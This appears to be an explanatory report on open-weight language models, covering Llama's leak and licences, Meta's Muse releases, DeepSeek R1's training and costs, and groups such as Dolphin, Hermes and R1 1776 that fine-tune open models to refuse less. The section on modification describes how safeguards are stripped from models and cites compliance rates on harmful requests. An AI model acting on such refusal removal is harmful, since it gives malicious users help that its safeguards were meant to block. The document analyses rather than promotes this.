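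LLaMA came from Meta's research laboratory, which regularly shares code, data and models with other scientists, as Joëlle Pineau, then the company's vice-president of AI research, explained in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*. But Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that forbade commercial use. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those already on private computers.

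A single recipient can cause a leak of this kind. If a developer sends its weights to 1,000 approved researchers, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of passing them on, the chance that nobody does is 0.995^1000, or less than 1%. With ten recipients, it would be about 95%. A developer can therefore be right about almost every applicant and still lose control of the weights. Anthropic avoided this risk with Mythos Preview by never giving its partners the weights.

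Leahy and the two Brown graduates had needed borrowed processors, a large collection of text and some guesswork about OpenAI's settings to copy GPT-2. The person who leaked LLaMA needed only the file, and everyone who downloaded it got the original model rather than an approximation. But LLaMA was not a frontier model. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and it answered 86.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. The leak did not change the licence, so although a student could experiment with the weights at little risk, a company that built a product on them would have given Meta grounds to sue.

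### The commercial licence and the 405-billion-parameter model

Meta removed that obstacle on 18 July 2023, when it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed free commercial use. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time needed separate permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. The licence also forbade using Llama 2's outputs to improve any other language model. Pineau told Computer Weekly that an applied team working on products, rather than the research laboratory, had developed Llama 2 and Llama 3. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 68.9% on MMLU. This was close to the 70% scored by GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but far below GPT-4's score.

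Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, came much closer to the best closed models. In Meta's tests, it scored 88.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7%. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The training took about 31 million hours on H100 processors. At $2 an hour, the rate the Olmo team assumed for its own model, it would have cost about $62 million. That is more than twenty times the cost of Olmo 3, but only about 0.04% of Meta's revenue that year.

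The new licence also let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, provided the names of those models began with "Llama". Developers barred by OpenAI's terms from distilling GPT-4o could now legally distil a Llama model of similar ability.

### Why an advertising company gave models away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the decision in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published alongside the 405-billion-parameter model. In *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, Bender (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg compared closed AI to the proprietary versions of the Unix operating system, which lost out to the freely available Linux. Zuckerberg also argued that Meta's business did not depend on keeping the weights private.

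The economic idea behind this is older than language models. Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. A company that sells ink gains when printers become so cheap that nobody makes much money on them. Meta sells advertising, and it needs language models for the assistants and tools that keep people and advertisers on its apps. If it had to buy the models from a rival, the rival could raise the price or impose conditions. Zuckerberg gave the example of Apple, whose rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could offer its users. Lambert connects this idea to Meta when he lists the reasons people support open models.

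This argument justifies giving away a model that cost tens of millions of dollars only if four conditions hold. First, Meta must not lose sales by doing so. In 2024 it had none to lose, because it did not charge for access to its models. Second, outsiders must improve the model or make it cheaper to run, in ways that Meta can use. Zuckerberg wrote that this would not happen if Meta were the only company using Llama. He cited Meta's published server designs, which suppliers had adopted as a standard, saving the company billions. Third, rivals must gain little from seeing the weights. Zuckerberg thought they would gain little, because he expected AI to remain so competitive that no single model would give anyone a large lead. Fourth, the savings must exceed the cost of training, which has risen with each generation.

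Even if all this holds, it follows only that Meta gains when somebody publishes a strong model, not that Meta should pay to build it. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one at the time, and Meta could study and use it for free. Zuckerberg told investors that month that one open model would become a global standard, and that it should be American for the country's advantage. That gives an American company a reason to pay, but only if developers choose the American model.

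### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, two weeks after Llama passed one billion downloads. Zuckerberg said in a video quoted in NDTV's *Meta Launches Llama 4* (2025) that the company's goal was to build the world's leading AI and open-source it. Meta claimed that the mid-sized version, Maverick, beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks.

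Users were disappointed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the models mediocre or worse on nearly every independent test, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). Meta later admitted that it had fine-tuned special versions for prominent benchmarks, reported their scores and released different versions to the public, Fortune (2026) reports. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the special version of Maverick had come second, while the released one came 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which it had announced with nearly 2 trillion parameters.

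Llama 4 also excluded users by location, as closed labs do. Its licence gave no rights to individuals living in the European Union or to companies based there, so they had no permission to build on the file even though they could easily find it.

After Llama 4, Meta rebuilt its AI division. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. It also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On 8 April 2026 the new team launched Muse Spark but did not release the weights. People could use the model through Meta's assistant, and selected customers could use it in their own software through a private preview, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial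 Analysis, ranked the model behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Williams suspected that such scores overstated how useful the model was in practice. Still, Meta had stopped releasing the weights of its best models just as its models were becoming competitive again.

The Next Web (2026) attributed the closure to competition, arguing that open release shares private technical improvements with rivals who are trying to catch up. On this view, Zuckerberg had been wrong to assume that publishing a model gives little away. Competition explains only part of the decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had better models and would probably have learned less from Muse Spark's weights than weaker competitors would.

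The assumption that Meta had no sales to lose failed more clearly. The company was already preparing to offer outside access in April. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that it began charging for access to its models for the first time in July, with Muse Spark 1.1. A free copy of a model could now draw away paying customers. The other assumptions had weakened too. Outside developers had little reason to improve Llama 4, since few wanted to use it. Meta had also planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than a third of its revenue the year before, though those data centres also serve its advertising systems. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that the cost makes it hard to act on the idea of cheapening a complement.

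After the closure, developers who had built on Llama could keep using the models they had, but they did not get the newer versions they had expected. As of August 2026, Maverick scored 14 on Artificial Analysis' index, while an Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters scored 38. Llama's licence let people use what Meta had already published but did not require Meta to publish more. A company keeps releasing open models only as long as doing so suits its strategy, and Meta's strategy had changed within two years of Zuckerberg's letter.

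### Publishing one model and selling the next

On the day Muse Spark appeared, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Four months later, on 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored the model at 35, well above Maverick, and noted that it was Meta's first under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's closed flagship at the time, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57.

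Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words alongside Muse Glimmer. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that he argued a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models were needed to challenge those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. He also asked Washington to support such efforts. Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but took more than nine weeks to do so.

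Customers' needs had changed since the spring. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the reversal to a surge in the cost of running AI and to companies' wish to control the models they use. Chinese developers also led in open weights by then, which let Meta present itself as the American alternative. But Meta was still selling models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that giving one away cost it no revenue was no longer true.

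Meta reduced the conflict by publishing an older model and selling newer ones. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3, which scored up to 62 on the index used at the time, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 66 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). On 12 October Meta announced another two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and claimed that they rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, as AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Meta released the promised weights three days later. By then a customer who wanted Meta's best model had to pay for Wonder, so the free release probably cost Meta few sales.

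### What Meta released in October

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Each of its specialised layers contains 256 blocks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The model accepts text, images, audio and video, and answers in text. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. Meta built it mainly for programming and for long tasks with little supervision.

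As with DeepSeek-V3, the main obstacle to running Muse Spark Open privately is memory rather than computation. Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026) says the model needs at least 700 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory when its weights are compressed to four bits each. Meta worked with Apple to make it run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Mint. In Apple's test, four of these machines together produced more than 36 tokens a second, according to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026). That is faster than most people read, but slow for a program that writes and tests code for hours. A small company could run the model privately on such hardware, but most individuals would have to rent access to it from a host.

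Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own service. According to Mint, Meta said the model met release criteria based on its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Meta therefore both wrote the criteria and judged whether the model met them. Aleinikov sums up the safety results as fewer jailbreaks but more refusals.

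Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Independent tests by Artificial Analysis, whose figures Aleinikov collected the day after the release, support the claim. Muse Spark Open scored 39, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Artificial Analysis named as the leading American open-weight model on the day Muse Spark Open came out, scored 26. The best Chinese models scored higher than Muse Spark Open.

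| | Muse Spark Open | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 816 billion | 753 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Artificial Analysis index | 39 | 45 | 44 |
| Average cost of a task in the index | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| Tokens produced per second | 102 | 67 | 43 |

Muse Spark Open costs almost the same per token as GLM-5.3 but generates about half as many tokens to complete a task. For a company with thousands of routine jobs, this saving may matter more than six points on a general index.

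Meta's own results are more favourable. In its comparison, Muse Spark Open came first on MCP-Atlas, a test of choosing and using software tools, with 89.2, and on JobBench, a set of workplace tasks, with 61.8. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where Kimi K3 scored 85. Meta tested the competing models with its own harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, and the choice of harness can change a score considerably. Aleinikov notes that Z.ai and Moonshot both report higher Terminal-Bench results for their models than Meta does.

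It is unclear whether the open version is weaker than the closed Muse Spark 1.2 it came from. In early September the closed model was three points behind GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis' index, and in October the open one was six points behind. The extra safety training may have made the open model less capable, but Artificial Analysis had also revised the index in between, lowering GLM-5.3's score from 60 to 45. Meta has claimed that Wonder matches the best closed models, and if that is true, Muse Spark Open is well behind Wonder.

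The licence includes an acceptable-use policy, requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, and requires anyone who builds a product on the model to display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open". The hosting condition fits badly with the argument of 2024. A company that only wanted language models to be cheap would welcome hosts that undercut one another, but one that sells access to its own models has a reason to control them. Muse Glimmer, which is much less capable, has no such condition. GLM-5.3, the stronger Chinese model, is effectively free of conditions for any company with less than $10 billion in revenue, so a business that wants to avoid depending on a supplier's terms gets more freedom from Z.ai than from Meta.

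Meta had probably lost its lead among American developers to Thinking Machines by 17 November. By then, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small was one point behind GLM-5.3 in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, while Muse Spark Open had been six points behind GLM-5.3 a month earlier. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the November comparison used a newer version of the index that weighs different tests.

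## Individuals who modify open models to refuse less

Many people who downloaded Llama could change how it behaved, even though few could have trained it themselves. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove most of the refusals its developer trained into it. Individuals and small groups have done this since 2023 and published the modified models, so a user tired of a closed model's refusals can switch to one of these.

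### Dolphin, Hermes and R1 1776

Eric Hartford, an independent AI researcher, started the Dolphin series by fine-tuning models that larger developers had released. *Dolphin 2.2 70B* was based on Llama 2. The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, and DailyAI reported that Hartford released a Dolphin version about a week later. Cognitive Computations, the group Hartford founded, based *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* on the smallest Llama 3.1 model.

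Sponsors supplied much of the computing. For Dolphin 3.0, three companies lent a total of 40 processors, and the chip maker Cerebras ran the models that labelled the training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a grant for the first Dolphin. Lambert suggests that some investors support open models to protect the companies they have invested in, which may explain the grant. Dolphin also has paying customers, such as Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models and commissioned a Dolphin version of a Mistral model.

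On the Dolphin 3.0 page, the developers address businesses and complain that the companies behind closed models control the system prompt, change or withdraw versions, apply the same rules to every customer and can read every query. An unmodified Llama on a private server would already solve all of these problems except the uniform rules, which call for a modified model.

Dolphin's developers have published few measurements. dphn's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano* reports that a 2026 version, built on a small model from the American company Arcee AI, answered 100% of test prompts, while the original answered 77%. The developers say performance did not suffer but give no ability scores. Dolphin 3.0 has public leaderboard scores, including 76 on an instruction-following test and 22 on a hard general-knowledge exam, but its page gives none for Meta's own version, so a reader cannot tell what the modification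 changed.

Nous Research, an American start-up, works on a larger scale. It raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm, and several companies donated computing power for its Hermes 4 models, released that August. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, which started from Llama 3.1, and one with 14 billion, which started from Alibaba's Qwen3.

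Nous trained each model on about 56 billion tokens. Training the largest took roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/280 of what Meta had used to train the original. It used 71,616 processor-hours on Nvidia B200s, which would cost around $290,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. At the same rate, the smallest model would have cost about $18,000, which a small company or a determined hobbyist could afford.

Nous wanted models that it calls neutrally aligned. It complained that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers or put policy first even when a prompt was clearly fictional. To measure refusals, it wrote RefusalBench, a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually decline. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm and human trafficking, where Nous counts a refusal as the right answer. The largest Hermes model scored 57.1 when it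 reasoned before answering, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 405B and 11.3 for GPT-5. But xAI's Grok 4, a closed model, scored 51.3, so a closed lab can also release a model that refuses much less than its competitors' models do.

The 14-billion-parameter Hermes allows the clearest comparison of ability, because Nous also tested Alibaba's finished version of the same model. Nous scored both on answers given after reasoning.

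| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench (higher means fewer refusals) | 74.3 | 42.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 |

Hermes refused less than Alibaba's version of Qwen3 but was clearly worse at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Refusing less may not have caused these losses. Nous started with Qwen3 from before Alibaba's final training and did its own final training instead. That training was probably just less effective than Alibaba's, which had far more staff and computing power behind it.

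Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, wanted to use DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. Ollama, a site that distributes models, gives one of Perplexity's examples: when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 recited the government's position on Taiwan instead of answering. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1 without first reducing this bias.

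In February 2025 Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, under the permissive MIT licence and also offered it on its own platform. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China and Perplexity trained the model on factual answers to some 40,000 prompts about them. According to the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the result itself on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, with people and language models as judges, and the model kept its reasoning ability. The retraining concerned only Chinese censorship, so R1's other refusals presumably stayed much the same.

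In an independent test of a wider range of modified models, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gave 20 modified models and five unmodified ones 50 requests, most of them for harmful or illegal help. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Even models published as free of refusals failed to comply about a fifth of the time, although Sokhansanj counted nonsensical answers as refusals.

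### How many modified models there are

Researchers' totals for modified models differ because they count different kinds of models. Sokhansanj found 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face by 9 September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads. Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million. But their count included ordinary base models that had never been trained to refuse, such as Mistral 7B, which alone accounted for 20 million downloads.

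The most recent detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 12,360 Hugging Face pages for models modified to refuse less, but only 3,471 held a newly modified model. Most of the others held compressed copies for home computers. The number has kept growing since. Under one common label for such models, Hugging Face listed about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News found more than 8,000 that autumn.

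These models are still a small part of open AI. The 8,608 that Sokhansanj counted were less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face. By the same date, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all 8,608 combined. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since someone who downloads the same model onto three machines is counted three times.

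Use of these modified models is concentrated in a few families. Dolphin 3.0 had 92,782 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026, two years after Meta released the model it is based on. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend modified models, and 30% of them relied on Dolphin. R1 1776 had about 405,000 downloads on Ollama by June 2026.

### The case for modification and the case against

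Hartford gave his reasons in *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay that Dolphin's developers still link to. He accepts that a chatbot on a public website should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but he objects to one company's rules applying to everyone, including people who run a model privately.

Hartford's bluntest argument is that a model on somebody's own computer should answer the question it is asked, just as a car goes where its owner drives it. His group, now called Quixi AI, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values, an allusion to the American right to bear arms. Critics can reply that Hartford also publishes the model, and cannot know what the strangers who download it intend. He answers that users are responsible for what they do with a model, just as they are with a knife. That may settle who is to blame after a crime, but it does not stop people from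 using the model to commit one.

The argument from fiction and research is stronger, because the people it concerns are doing nothing wrong. Novelists write about murder and torture, and Hartford complains that many models won't help them. He also defends plain curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is legal and very different from building one. A developer could meet much of this complaint by refusing more selectively, and Nous took a step in that direction when it decided that three categories of refusal were worth keeping. But novelists can use a modified model at once, without waiting for a closed model's developer to make such a change.

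Hartford also makes a political argument. Many open models of 2023 were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and he thought they had absorbed a liberal American outlook along with OpenAI's refusals. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model. One reader objected in a comment that whoever corrects a bias must first decide what counts as bias, and may only replace it with another. R1 1776 is open to this objection, because Perplexity, an American company, chose both the topics and the answers. But Hartford was asking for choice rather than neutrality. He denied that there is one correct set of values for a model, and a person who distrusts both DeepSeek and Perplexity can look for a third version or make one. Perplexity's change is also easier to defend than most, because it replaced evasions with factual claims that readers can check.

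The main argument against modification is that it helps everyone who downloads the result. A model that will describe a poisoning for a novelist will do the same for a poisoner, and no company is monitoring its use to tell them apart. Defenders of modification can reply that refusals never did much to stop determined people. AI as Normal Technology's *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that alignment training protects ordinary users well from unintended harm, and that critics expect too much of it when they want it to stop adversaries.

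This reply is only partly convincing. A ready-made model saves malicious people from having to get around refusals, which matters most for those with little skill. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious. If refusals mainly prevent accidents, removing them also creates a risk for ordinary users. A business that runs a public chatbot on Dolphin loses the protection that works best, unless it adds its own rules. Hartford's essay recommends refusals for such services, yet Dolphin's developers market the model to businesses and leave the rules to them.

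### What a modifier cannot add

Modifying a model to refuse less adds little to what it can do. If the model has learned almost nothing about a subject, it will still give poor answers after its refusals are removed. A developer can therefore reduce the risk from modification by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight models.

Nous built the largest Hermes on Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to reason at length, and taught it to do so partly with worked solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1 models. Hermes scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics test when it reasoned at length and only 10.6 when it didn't. The newer of those R1 models scored slightly higher, at 83.1.

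Modifiers therefore have to wait for larger developers to release new base models. In August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, Nous was still building its best model on weights that Meta had published thirteen months earlier. Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models jumped after major releases and grew more slowly in 2025, when fewer notable base models appeared. According to 10a Labs, the share of new modified releases built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has been roughly half since then. Alibaba's Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese total. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability rather than to any preference for Chinese models.

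A modified model remains subject to the original licence. Meta's acceptable-use policy, for example, still applies to a Llama model after someone has removed its refusals, though Meta can hardly enforce the policy when the model runs on a private computer.

Few hosting companies offer modified versions of the largest open-weight models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one such version among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts. Modifiers mostly work on models small enough to run on a home computer, and 41% of the modified models that 10a Labs counted had 3 to 8 billion parameters. A user who wants fewer refusals therefore usually has to accept a much weaker model than the closed one that refused.

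Most people who modify open models use the smaller Qwen models, so Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship does not yet affect them. If the large developers stopped publishing weights altogether, the makers of Dolphin and Hermes, like Prime Intellect, would have only old models to start from.

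## DeepSeek R1 and the reasons a company gives its model away

People who modify open models depend on larger companies to publish strong new weights, and since 2025 many of those companies have been Chinese. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, attracted the most attention with R1, which it released on 20 January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released the weights under the permissive MIT licence but did not release the training data. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. CTV News reported that investors sold technology shares that month because they feared cheaper models would threaten Nvidia and other leaders.

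DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng ran the fund before he founded DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), he said he had set up a separate company for large models because they had no direct connection with trading.

### How close R1 came to o1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's steps and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from V3, its general model of the month before, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and properly laid out. The training then scored every answer against the others in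 its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely. An older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how good an answer will be. DeepSeek's method doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and computation.

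DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics test, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check its own work. But those answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the training on checkable problems. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples and ran a last round of training that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

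| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and most programming tests but answered fewer factual questions correctly. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1's service was hard to reach from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently. But R1 also matched o1 in users' votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), where on 24 January the two shared first place with a Google model after the site corrected for the style of the answers.

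OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December, so R1's capability lag was six weeks to four months, depending on which o1 release is counted. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, before R1 came out.

DeepSeek later fell further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

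DeepSeek's current models belong to its V4 line. In September 2026, VentureBeat reported that V4.1 Flash scored 39 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with Muse Spark Open and behind GLM-5.3 and the best closed models. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that DeepSeek has models near or above one trillion parameters but none above two trillion, which makes them smaller than Kimi K3.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

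The low cost of DeepSeek's models drew as much attention as their ability. The famous figure is for V3 and comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which DeepSeek multiplied the hours its processors had worked on the model by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The processors were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a similar calculation for R1, which the table adds to the one for V3.

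| Stage | H800 processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

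The $294,000 that many headlines gave as R1's cost is the sum of the last three stages, which turned V3 into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

The reported 2.8 million hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict what a model like V3 should need and got about 2.5 million. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B suggests that V3 was cheaper mainly because it uses so few of its parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used. Meta's and DeepSeek's processors each did roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so V3 took fewer hours because it needed fewer operations.

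At the same GPU rental price, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about eleven times as much as training V3. That is much less than the factor of fifty that *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* repeats for "comparable models".

The V3 report says that its $5.6 million cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, training methods and data. The figure for R1 omits earlier experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 processors. Neither figure covers salaries, and the R1 paper names more than 150 contributors. Both also leave out the cost of the text that DeepSeek collected. OpenAI's models had written some of that text, though DeepSeek denies adding such text to V3's training data on purpose.

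Hardware is probably the largest omission. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists comparable Nvidia processors at about $25,000 and $32,000. At the lower price, the cluster's processors would cost about $51 million, not counting servers, networking and a building. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

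According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 processors of the H100's generation, which would be worth more than $1.2 billion at $25,000 each. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 A100s. The larger stock would have served many projects besides V3.

A developer that already has DeepSeek's method, a suitable collection of text and access to a cluster might repeat the final training run for about $6 million, but working out the method first would cost far more.

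### Liang's stated reasons

In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, half a year before R1, Liang explained why DeepSeek publishes its work. He argued that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology changes this fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw a company's lasting advantage as a team that knows how to make the next discovery. He thought publishing helps to build such a team because researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and the company earns respect and becomes more attractive to work for. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also hoped that other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models, leaving DeepSeek free to do research.

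The evidence fits his account of the team. Liang said the people behind V2, the model before V3, were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and that none had returned from abroad. The revised R1 paper marks only five contributors as having left.

It is harder to tell how much of this loyalty comes from publishing, because a closed laboratory could also offer the working conditions Liang describes. In 2026 he told investors that assigned work should take up no more than half of a researcher's time, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also told staff they generally don't work overtime and have no performance targets.

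Liang's claim that publishing costs DeepSeek nothing is less convincing. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs R1 on its own machines or pays another host to run it. It can still sell access because most customers don't want to run such a large model themselves. *Beyond Release* recommends running V3 on eight H200 processors, which would cost about $256,000 at $32,000 each.

In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day's use of its service could bring in $562,027, or 545% more than the cost of running it. This assumed that every token was sold at R1's full price. Much of the use was free or discounted, so actual income was lower. By the summer of 2026 Liang was talking to investors about hundreds of millions of dollars a year in revenue from business customers.

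### The reasons others suggest

One common explanation is that publishing weights wins users abroad who would not trust a Chinese service. A company that sends its documents to DeepSeek's servers must worry about who can read them there, but it can run R1 on its own servers without sending anything to China. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gained trust, worldwide use and a recognised brand this way, but gave up revenue.

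Download counts support the part about use. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model there. The counts don't show that DeepSeek released R1 for this purpose. Liang has shown little interest in winning consumers and told investors that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025.

Another explanation is that a follower loses less by publishing than a leader does. OpenAI has methods that nobody else has, and it already knows most of what a company behind it would reveal. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with half of the gap coming from model design and training and half from data. If he was right, the leaders had little to learn from DeepSeek.

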